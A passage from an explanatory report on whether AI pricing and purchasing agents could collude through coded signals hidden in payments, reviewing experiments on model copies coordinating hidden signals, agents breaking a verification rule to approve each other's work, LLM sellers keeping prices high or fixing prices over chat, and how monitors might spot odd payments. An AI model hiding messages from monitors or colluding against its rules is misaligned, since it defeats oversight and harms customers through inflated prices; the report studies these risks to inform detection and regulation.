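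More capable models did not collude more. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in place. Without the rule, its copies settled on one title and shared answers in 55% of the cases where they could, so they were able to coordinate, and the rule stopped them.

A page title is much easier to guess than a code. The copies only had to find the same page, where the answers were written as plain numbers. Tan and colleagues note that other studies have found weaker agreement when two models must choose exactly the same scheme for hiding messages.

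Shirnin and Kudelya came closer to testing a code. They gave one copy of a model two words and told it which was the target. It wrote a description of each word, and a second copy, which saw only the descriptions, had to identify the target. They ran every pair twice, switching the target, and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

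Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could write anything, often by announcing the target. Most did far worse when they had to hide the signal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded 92% of the time after the researchers excluded obvious signals, but the next best model scored 64% and the other five scored below 40%, with the lowest at 5%. Some failures originated mainly with the sender. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often used up its allotted text while reconsidering how to hide the signal.

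The model that screened for obvious signals played a casual reader and did not search for codes, so Gemini's 92% success rate does not show that it could fool a determined monitor. Success fell to between 40% and 83% when the sender and receiver came from different model families, even though the 30 word pairs in that test were chosen because all three models had handled them well with their own copies.

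Most importantly for payments, both copies knew they were playing a signalling game. When Shirnin and Kudelya informally tried a few times with a receiver that did not know to look for a signal, they saw no successful coordination. A purchasing agent that receives a slightly odd price is in much the same position as that receiver.

### Messages of ten bare numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, studied messages that look more like payments. They ran 26,880 games between pairs of agents, using four models: GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played against itself in four standard games, in which a player either cooperates or doesn't:

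- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.
- In Snowdrift, each would rather leave the work to the other, but the worst outcome is that nobody does it.
- In the Stag Hunt, cooperating pays best, but only if the other player cooperates too.
- In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice.

The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality. Some pairs played once and others played ten rounds. In the main condition, the researchers told the agents to send each other a message of exactly ten numbers, with no words and no assigned meaning. For comparison, they asked some agents for ten random numbers without mentioning communication, and showed others numbers from a computer's random-number generator. Other pairs wrote to each other in English or exchanged nothing.

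In every game, every model's instructed messages were less random than the generator's output. On a scale where 1 is completely random, GPT-4o's decimal messages in single-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.50. The generator scored 0.98, and GPT-4o scored about 0.96 when it tried to produce random numbers.

The agents mostly repeated numbers from the game's payoffs. In Harmony, mutual cooperation earns each player 5, and fives made up 65% of the numbers GPT-4o sent in single-round games and 83% in ten-round games. When the agents had to write in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that obscures the link with the payoffs, GPT-4o's messages became much more varied.

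Payoffs are natural focal points because both agents can see them, but two agents can favour the same numbers without giving them the same meaning. In 18 of 50 Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent a row of fours and the selfish one a row of threes. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those games and refused in the other nine, so its fours did not predict what it would do.

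Buscemi and colleagues also checked whether agents reacted to the numbers they received. For each combination of model, game, personalities and number format, they tested whether an agent's choice varied with the most common number in its partner's message. About 5% of combinations should pass this test by chance.

| Source of the numbers | Combinations that passed, single round | Combinations that passed, ten rounds |
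|---|---|---|
| Agents with instructions to communicate | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents with instructions to produce random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random-number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Agents' choices therefore varied with numbers that other agents had produced, but not with truly random ones. In single-round games, this happened about as often when the sender had no instruction to communicate, which suggests that receivers were responding to patterns rather than decoding a message. An agent's choice might instead have followed its own numbers, which its partner's reply partly echoed. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, and both saw the whole exchange before they chose.

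The effects on cooperation were unpredictable. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one in a single round of the Stag Hunt, instructed numbers cut cooperation from 52% to 35%. Two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they exchanged numbers, but only 2% when they wrote in English. Mistral Large's cooperative agents cooperated much less in the same game after seeing the generator's meaningless output.

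This evidence bears only indirectly on payments, because the researchers told the agents to communicate and the agents sent the numbers as messages rather than as payments. Ten numbers of up to three digits can carry almost 100 bits and cost the sender nothing, whereas the amount of a 30-cent payment can carry about 10 bits and must look like a plausible price. Buscemi and colleagues say that they did not find a shared code and did not study signalling that arises without instructions. They also used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with words suggest that newer models could do better.

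### Coordination that lasts

If two agents did arrive at a code, they might be slow to give it up. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied what keeps coordination going once it has formed. Two agents checked each other's programming work and were allowed to approve it only after reading the complete record of how the other had done it. Messages were limited to 200 characters, which was too short for the record, so the agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. However, they earned a reward for each correct verdict, and approving usually brought that reward. Many pairs came to approve each other's work without the record. The game had no prices or payments, and the agents needed no hidden code.

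Cahyono saved the histories of 45 such pairs, 15 for each of three models, and restarted them with something changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ends, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward ends, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
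| Reward ends, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, while deleting only part of them often didn't. Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. When the reward was gone, the replacement never approved unverified work, so the pair stopped colluding. The remaining agent still approved it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward was still in place, the pair often began colluding again, even if the replacement was a different model.

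Cahyono describes this collusion as a convention, but it looks more like a habit that each agent had learned from its own record. It doesn't quite fit Lewis's definition of a convention, because the remaining agent kept to it even with a partner that never did. Whether a pricing arrangement would last in the same way is unknown. Cahyono tried two market games with GPT-6-Luna, but fresh agents did not reliably compete in them, so there was no normal behaviour to compare with.

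A deployer can inspect and erase an agent's memory. Erasing it would remove a code that the agent had learned through trade, at least until it learned another. It would do little about a code based on focal points, because a wiped agent would probably find the same options obvious again. Tan's copies began with no shared history and still chose the same page titles.

### From messages to payments

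None of these studies or incident reports documents AI agents signalling to each other through payments. The third premise clearly holds when one deployer gives both agents the code, and it is plausible for copies of one model that know they should look for a signal. It is weakest for agents that run on different models, belong to rival companies and have no hint that a price might mean something else. Such agents might develop a code over a long series of trades, but none of these experiments tested that. They might also not need one, because simple pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

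## How pricing agents coordinate without any message

Those programs bear on the fourth premise of the worry, that a code gives agents something they could not get by watching each other's prices. If sellers' agents can keep prices high by reacting to one another, they have less reason to hide messages in their payments. The same is true of the two purchasing agents, who gain by keeping their bids low.

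Economists compare prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is what each seller would charge if it cared only about today's profit and took its rivals' prices as given. For identical products, this price is close to cost, because buyers go to the cheapest seller. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive.

Most of the experiments below use a simulated market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) adopted in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each unit costs 1 to make, and a seller that charges p_i wins this share of customers:

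q_i = exp[(2 − p_i) / 0.25] / (1 + Σ exp[(2 − p_j) / 0.25])

The sum covers every seller, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. As a seller raises its price, it loses customers gradually. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

### When high prices last

Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price each have a reason to cheat, since a small price cut would win customers from the other. What can stop them is the prospect of retaliation. Suppose that after any cut, both sellers charge the competitive price for ever. Let π_coll be a seller's profit per period while prices stay high, π_dev its profit in the period when it undercuts, and π_comp its profit at the competitive price. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Keeping the price high is then worth π_coll / (1 − δ), while undercutting is worth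 π_dev + δπ_comp / (1 − δ). Keeping it high is at least as good if

δ ≥ (π_dev − π_coll) / (π_dev − π_comp)

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) use this condition in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and stress that every seller has to meet it, because one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

The condition simplifies when n sellers offer identical products and share the monopoly profit M equally. Each earns M/n by cooperating, almost M by undercutting slightly, and nothing at the competitive price, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. In the simulated market, where products differ, Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.4 for two sellers.

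Software that frequently changes prices can easily meet these thresholds. Even at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar next week is worth 0.998 dollars today, so impatience alone would not stop ten sellers that update their prices weekly from coordinating.

Noticing a price cut may be harder. If a seller detects a rival's cut only with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold rises to

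δ ≥ (π_dev − π_coll) / [π_dev − π_coll + ρ(π_coll − π_comp)]

For two sellers of identical products, this equals 1 / (1 + ρ). It is 0.5 if they notice every price cut and 0.91 if they notice one in ten. A public ledger should make cuts easier to notice, because even a secret discount leaves a permanent record. But the ledger doesn't show what the buyer received, so a low payment could also mean a smaller purchase.

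The theory shows which prices can last, but not how sellers reach them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that sufficiently patient sellers can sustain almost any price from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Experiments are needed to find out which of these prices a particular program reaches.

### Programs that learned to punish

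Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from charging each possible price after each possible pair of prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 pairs and 3,375 entries. Each program updated one entry per period, choosing prices at random at first and experimenting less over time. The programs had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

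In 1,000 runs of the main version, pairs of programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive ones. Groups of three got 64% and groups of four got 56%.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the price war usually ended within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%.

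This test matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. A program that failed to find its best price might also charge too much, but a rival could undercut it without retaliation. Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, count high prices as collusion only when a pattern of reward and punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

These programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle with mid-range settings. At one price change a minute, that is about 19 months, and few companies would tolerate that much random pricing.

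There is some evidence from real markets, however. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, some of which had adopted pricing software. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had just predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the programs raised margins by reacting to each other, although margins can't show whether the programs punished price cuts the way the Q-learning programs did.

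### Language models get there faster

Language models don't need a long period of random pricing to coordinate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sides' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a computer.

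The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was important, and the second included a remark that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, which led to profits close to the monopoly level and some prices above the monopoly price.

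The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues restarted runs from early points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. On average, agents also lowered their prices after a rival did, and this reaction faded over several periods. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so other causes probably contributed.

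The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Fish and colleagues also found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders gain by bidding low, so of their tests, this is the closest to the case of the two purchasing agents.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions, but in only 29% with the version that mentioned charging less. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The wording affected prices in both studies, but only GPT-4 overcharged with both versions.

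### When the agents differ

In these experiments, both sellers usually ran the same model with the same instructions and information. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time. Their main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of 0. They ran each combination ten times, then ran some of them five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far the average price was from the competitive price.

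| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both impatient | About 0% | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, because differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models. But the monopoly price in this market is only 31% above the competitive price, so the mismatched GPT-5-mini pairs still charged more than a monopolist would. Impatient GPT-5-mini pairs charged barely more than cost, although even a seller that cared only about immediate profit could have earned more by raising its price. Because this model seems to have priced too high in one case and too low in the other, its results are hard to interpret as careful strategy.

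Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did more to prevent collusion. Prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled within 1,000 periods. Pairing the larger DeepSeek model with a smaller version had almost no effect on the final price, although the agents took more than twice as long to reach it.

Adding sellers also appeared to break collusion. Keppo and colleagues report prices 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. But they measured every group against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Applying the demand formula to each group gives a different picture:

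| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

By this measure, sellers charged 23% too much when there were four of them and 15% too much when there were five, even though the figure for five is based on the lowest price any of them charged in the final period. When there were three, they reached the full monopoly price, perhaps partly because it is a round number.

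Lee tested what happens when sellers use models from different companies. The test used each company's cheapest model: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The table shows the share of the possible extra profit that sellers earned, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

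| Sellers in the market | Extra profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because its prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because customers got a good deal.

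Mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than uniform ones overall, and some were more profitable. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. The other differences are weaker evidence because none remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied sellers that choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, it also found that pairs running models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

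The models' opening prices explain much of Lee's result. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices fell quickly at first, but after about 30 periods Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing theirs, so prices stayed near the level they had reached. Markets with two Gemini sellers started at higher prices and often settled at higher prices too. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, and every seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

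This looks different from the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its price in response to a rival's new price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this in markets they shared with Gemini, charging about six cents less and earning considerably more. By the stricter definition, these prices may reflect inertia more than collusion, but customers paid too much in either case.

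Bichler and colleagues looked instead at what each agent could see, using a tougher market in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high, leaving customers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and set a range of prices for 25 or 50 periods at a time. These agents competed, and customers got 95% of the gains.

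In further tests on the market with differing products, hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved how far prices exceeded the competitive level. Changing the form in which agents gave their prices made little difference. The result for hidden prices fits what Keppo and colleagues found when one seller could not see the other's prices.

However, hiding prices does not reliably prevent coordination. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival often charged even more. It followed the rival to higher prices and earned 71% of the combined profit. Bichler and colleagues ran each such mixed market only once, so we can't tell from these runs how often this happens.

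The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the sellers' goals, information and type of algorithm, while Lee varied the company that made the model. Goals and information had large effects. A different model sometimes made collusion worse, so variety among AI providers does not reliably protect customers. The studies still disagree about Q-learning, since Fish and colleagues report that their results held when the sellers used different algorithms.

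### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down, with seven runs for each, using the instructions that had produced higher prices. Without intervention, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 8%, even though the agents saw only their lower profits, not the penalty rule. Adding a third seller with random prices around 1.47 lowered the average price to below the new competitive level.

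Keppo and colleagues got a much larger effect just by telling patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, which cut the average price from 2.31 to 1.04, almost down to cost. According to Lee, however, *Institutional AI* found that forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did. Both studies included GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The wording and the market also differed. A company would have little reason to give its agent such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had.

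### Is a price a message?

These agents could show each other only their prices, and some treated a price as a signal. One of Keppo's language-model agents wrote that it was holding its price at 1.59 to encourage cooperation. The Q-learning program it faced kept changing prices, and the agent eventually stopped trying to encourage cooperation and lowered its own price.

Under the four conditions set out earlier, a hidden message needs a shared code, and most of the behaviour in these experiments doesn't require one. Gemini's opening price was always 3.00, so a rival could not learn from it what that particular seller wanted. The agent that followed its rival upwards without seeing its prices could not have been reading a code in them. It responded to the customers its rival lost by charging more. Like the petrol station's price, a high price affects rivals through its commercial effect.

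Price changes that hardly any customer sees are harder to classify. An agent could raise its price for one second and then restore it, and lose almost no sales. If rivals learned to treat this as a proposal to raise prices, the meaning would come from a convention, much as it did with the fares that airlines posted before anyone could buy them. None of these studies reports such a convention, but their designs made one unlikely. Sellers set prices simultaneously and customers bought in every period, so agents could not change a price and withdraw it between sales.

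### Why the law cares

The distinction matters because competition law in both the European Union and the United States targets coordination, not high prices as such. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not establish a conspiracy, even if each knows what the others are doing.

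Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without going as far as an agreement. EU courts let a company adapt intelligently to its rivals' behaviour, but forbid direct or indirect contact meant to influence that behaviour. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the Court of Justice ruled that similar prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

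A message can change the legal outcome even when software delivers it. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a notice that it would cap their online discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the notice could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it.

Two agents that kept prices high only by watching each other would therefore probably break neither law. If they reached the same prices by exchanging coded offers, their companies could be liable under both, although courts have not settled how these rules apply when no person knew about the code. An investigator who found high prices would still need proof of coordination, which the hidden message could provide.

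Regulators have begun to press companies on this. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But Lee, writing in October 2026, still considers it unclear whether existing law covers collusion between autonomous agents, and how to assign liability when no person intended it. In Lee's experiments, the seller whose model pushed prices up often gained less than the sellers that followed, which complicates the question further.

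American enforcement has so far focused on shared data. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets the use of competitors' non-public information. Such a restriction would have little effect on agents that learn from a public ledger, where anyone can read what rivals' customers paid.

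## What a hidden message would add to tacit collusion

If agents can keep prices high by watching one another, a hidden code looks like a needless risk. The agents would have to arrive at a shared code, and their companies could be liable if it were discovered. The bidders in the American spectrum auction also seem to have gained little from adding codes to their retaliation.

People may reason the same way. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) argues that firms have less reason to form a cartel in markets where collusion is easy, because tacit coordination already brings them high profits.

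This objection to the fourth premise is most convincing when sellers can see their rivals' prices. Economists have long known that collusion is harder when sellers can't see them.

### Secret discounts and weak demand

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of information. Sellers have to find out who is secretly undercutting the agreed price, but they usually can't see a rival's private discounts. They can see customers leaving, but that also happens by chance.

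Discounts are harder to hide when many customers get them. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it will hear about at least one of n discounts with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000. A seller with many buyers can also infer more from its own sales. In one of Stigler's calculations, two sellers share a group of buyers, 95% of whom normally return to the same seller. A cheat could gain 6.9% in sales before its rival became suspicious if there were 20 buyers, but only 1.5% if there were 400.

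Two of Stigler's predictions support the objection. He expected collusion to work better against small buyers, and against buyers that reveal the prices they pay, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. Most agent payments are tiny, and x402 records them on a public ledger. But sellers can still hide discounts in details the ledger omits, such as the separate purchases in a batch.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled how a cartel could police itself despite this uncertainty. In their model, sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if demand is weak or if someone secretly produces too much. They cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, fight a price war for a fixed period, and then cooperate again. Nobody cheats, because cheating makes a price war more likely. But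 weak demand still starts price wars, and the sellers can't ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable.

Software can learn to collude without messages, even when sellers can cut prices secretly. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put Q-learning programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time, the programs learned to collude, using price wars that started harshly and then faded. But weak demand set off price wars here too, and each one cost the sellers profits that a message might have saved.

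### How one bit a week can help

In 2016 the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that in some markets, sellers can earn more by reporting their sales to each other than they ever could without communicating, even if nobody can check the reports. The sellers in their model, like those in Stigler's, can't see each other's prices or sales.

In a simple example, sellers A and B each earn an average of $10 a week at an agreed high price and $5 at the competitive price. If A secretly cuts its price, it earns $13 that week. Each week, demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. While both sellers keep to the high price, they both have a good week when demand is strong and a bad one when it is weak. If A cuts its price, it has a good week regardless of demand, and B's chance of a bad week rises from 50% to 60%.

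1. Without messages, B knows only that it had a bad week, which is weak evidence against A. To tell a 60% rate of bad weeks from a 50% rate, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, B would need records from about 265 weeks.
2. B could start a price war after every bad week anyway. But cooperation would then last only two weeks on average, making it worth just $10 more than competing from the start. By cheating, A raises its chance of losing that $10 by ten percentage points. This costs it $1 on average and gains it $3, so A cheats even if the price war would last for ever.
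3. Now suppose that at the end of each week, both sellers simultaneously report "good" or "bad", and that a mismatch starts a two-week price war. If neither cheats, the reports always match and there are no price wars.
4. If A cheats, its own sales no longer tell it what kind of week B had. Its best guess is "bad", which is wrong 40% of the time. A two-week price war would cost A $10, so cheating now costs $4 on average and gains only $3. A sticks to the high price.

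Seller A can lie in its report, but the scheme works because A's report has to match seller B's, and if A cheats on the price, it loses the information it needs to match them. The sellers must report at the same time, or the second could copy the first. Each report is a single bit, which one payment could easily carry.

The benefit depends on how quickly B could learn the same thing alone. If the sellers set new prices every minute and demand varied independently from one minute to the next, B could collect 265 observations in under four and a half hours. In practice a quiet spell can last all day, so B would learn more slowly. If payments were recorded on a public ledger, B might not need a report, because it could look up A's receipts. Looking them up would not work if A took some payments elsewhere or paid itself to disguise its sales.

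Real cartels have relied on reports like these. In the 1990s, producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, sent their sales figures to a manager at the Japanese company Ajinomoto, who turned them into scorecards for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. According to *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020), many collusive agreements involve self-reported sales, which may help the cartel even when nobody can verify them.

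### What language models did with messages

These theories assume sellers that calculate well, and language models may use messages less effectively. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a continuous double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. Each lot of metal cost the five sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the five buyers, so the competitive price was $90. In the main test, all ten agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with instructions to maximise profit.

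In each of 30 rounds, the auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the buyer and seller traded at the midpoint. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions in which sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and ten in which they couldn't. The basic instructions didn't suggest colluding. In further sessions, the researchers kept the messages and added oversight, urgency or both.

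| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised the average price by $2.81, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The effect on asking prices was clearer, since sellers that could talk kept asking for more than $90, while silent sellers stopped after the first ten rounds. But holding out for a high price meant fewer sales. Dividing total profit by average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers with messages therefore earned less in total, although the profit intervals also overlap.

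Under oversight, another model read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion, and the sellers knew this. Once it gave the highest score, all sellers had to keep their messages to five characters or fewer. Some still sent signals such as "wait" or a downward arrow, but prices fell below even those of the silent sellers. This was the closest the experiment came to a channel with very low capacity. However, the warning came with the character limit and may have mattered more.

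Agrawal and colleagues created urgency by adding a note to the sellers' instructions in which the company's chief executive threatened to decommission any agent that didn't keep healthy margins on its trades. With the note in place, prices rose by almost $6 and oversight made almost no difference. But the note also mentioned a score based on the average price of completed trades, so each seller had a reason to refuse low bids whatever the others did. The researchers acknowledge that the sellers may have kept prices high without colluding.

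Other tests show what agents say when they can talk, but not how much talking raises prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three sellers and three buyers could use a chat channel. Sellers used it to agree on minimum prices and on whose turn it was to win. In some games where sellers couldn't message each other, they arranged prices with individual buyers instead.

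Agreements between agents can also fail. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three newer models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Agents can use messages to propose a deal, but they need monitoring and punishment to make it last.

Experiments with people have found larger benefits from talking. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that talking raised profits for any number of sellers, with the largest gains in medium-sized industries. According to Copenhagen Business School's summary of the same research, also titled *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), groups kept colluding after they could no longer talk. An auditor who looked only at later trade would therefore miss the messages that made the collusion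 possible.

The effect of communication on prices also depends on what people say. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that exchanging hard information, which others can verify, raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. In an experiment, Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, found that communication raised prices only if it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. A code of one or two bits can only tell the receiver when to start a plan or which part to carry out, so both agents must already know the plan itself.

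### Tasks that need a message

A hidden message of a few bits is useful mainly when one agent knows something relevant to a decision that the others can't see. The others then have to be told or infer it from what that agent does. When every agent can see the relevant information, they can follow a fixed rule instead of sending a message.

| Task | Bits | Without a code | When a message helps |
|---|---|---|---|
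| Choosing which of four sellers wins | 2 | Take turns | Only the sellers know whose costs are lowest this time |
| Assigning a new customer to one of two sellers | 1 | Divide customers by region or past purchases | New customers don't fit the rule |
| Starting a joint price rise | 1 or more | Follow a leader, or wait for a public event such as a fee increase | No seller wants to go first |
| Acting at the same moment outside pricing | 1 | Act at a set time | The right moment depends on something only one agent has seen |
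| Reporting a good or bad week | 1 | Read public sales records, if they are complete | Sales are private |

To take turns, the agents still have to settle on an order. They could agree on one in a single early message, or choose an obvious one, such as letting whoever won longest ago go next. The two purchasing agents could use the public record of past purchases to decide which should bid low, and would need no further messages unless their deployers' needs changed.

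Firms can also divide customers tacitly. *Institutional AI* cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without communicating. Stigler thought that assigning every buyer to one seller would almost eliminate secret price cuts, because a discount could no longer win a rival's customers. He also noted that this is impractical where buyers come and go quickly, and that dividing up buyers obviously violates the Sherman Act.

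A price rise is harder to start because sellers have many high prices to choose from, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out. One seller can raise its price and hope that others follow. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents did this even against simple programs that undercut their rivals. The programs then based their own prices on the higher one. But raising the price first can be expensive, as it often was in Lee's mixed markets.

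Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, modelled sellers that expect rivals to match a price rise but don't know who will raise prices first or by how much. Prices rise, but stop short of the highest level that collusion could sustain. Agreeing on a price in advance could close this gap and spare the leader the losses from moving first. But openly announcing prices may not be enough. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* reports an experiment in which non-binding announcements helped sellers coordinate on a high price only under some conditions.

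In settings other than pricing, agents often have no market price to watch. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in the bluffing game Liar's Bar sent 1,869 messages over a secret channel in 31 games. About 80% of the messages revealed the sender's private hand, and nearly three-quarters contained a promise not to challenge the partner's plays. The players could have kept that promise through a standing rule, but they could not have learned each other's cards from a rotation or a public event.

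## What monitors can detect

The researchers who ran the Liar's Bar games could read every secret message, but a real monitor would first have to notice that a channel exists. The first half of the fifth premise concerns whether it could do so. That depends mostly on whether the monitor has only the public ledger, can rerun an agent's decisions, or can look inside the model.

### Looking for odd payments

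The simplest tests compare payments with the honest pattern. A monitor can count last digits or check whether the gaps between payments are unusually regular or irregular. In the earlier example, counting last digits exposed the careless code after about 38 payments.

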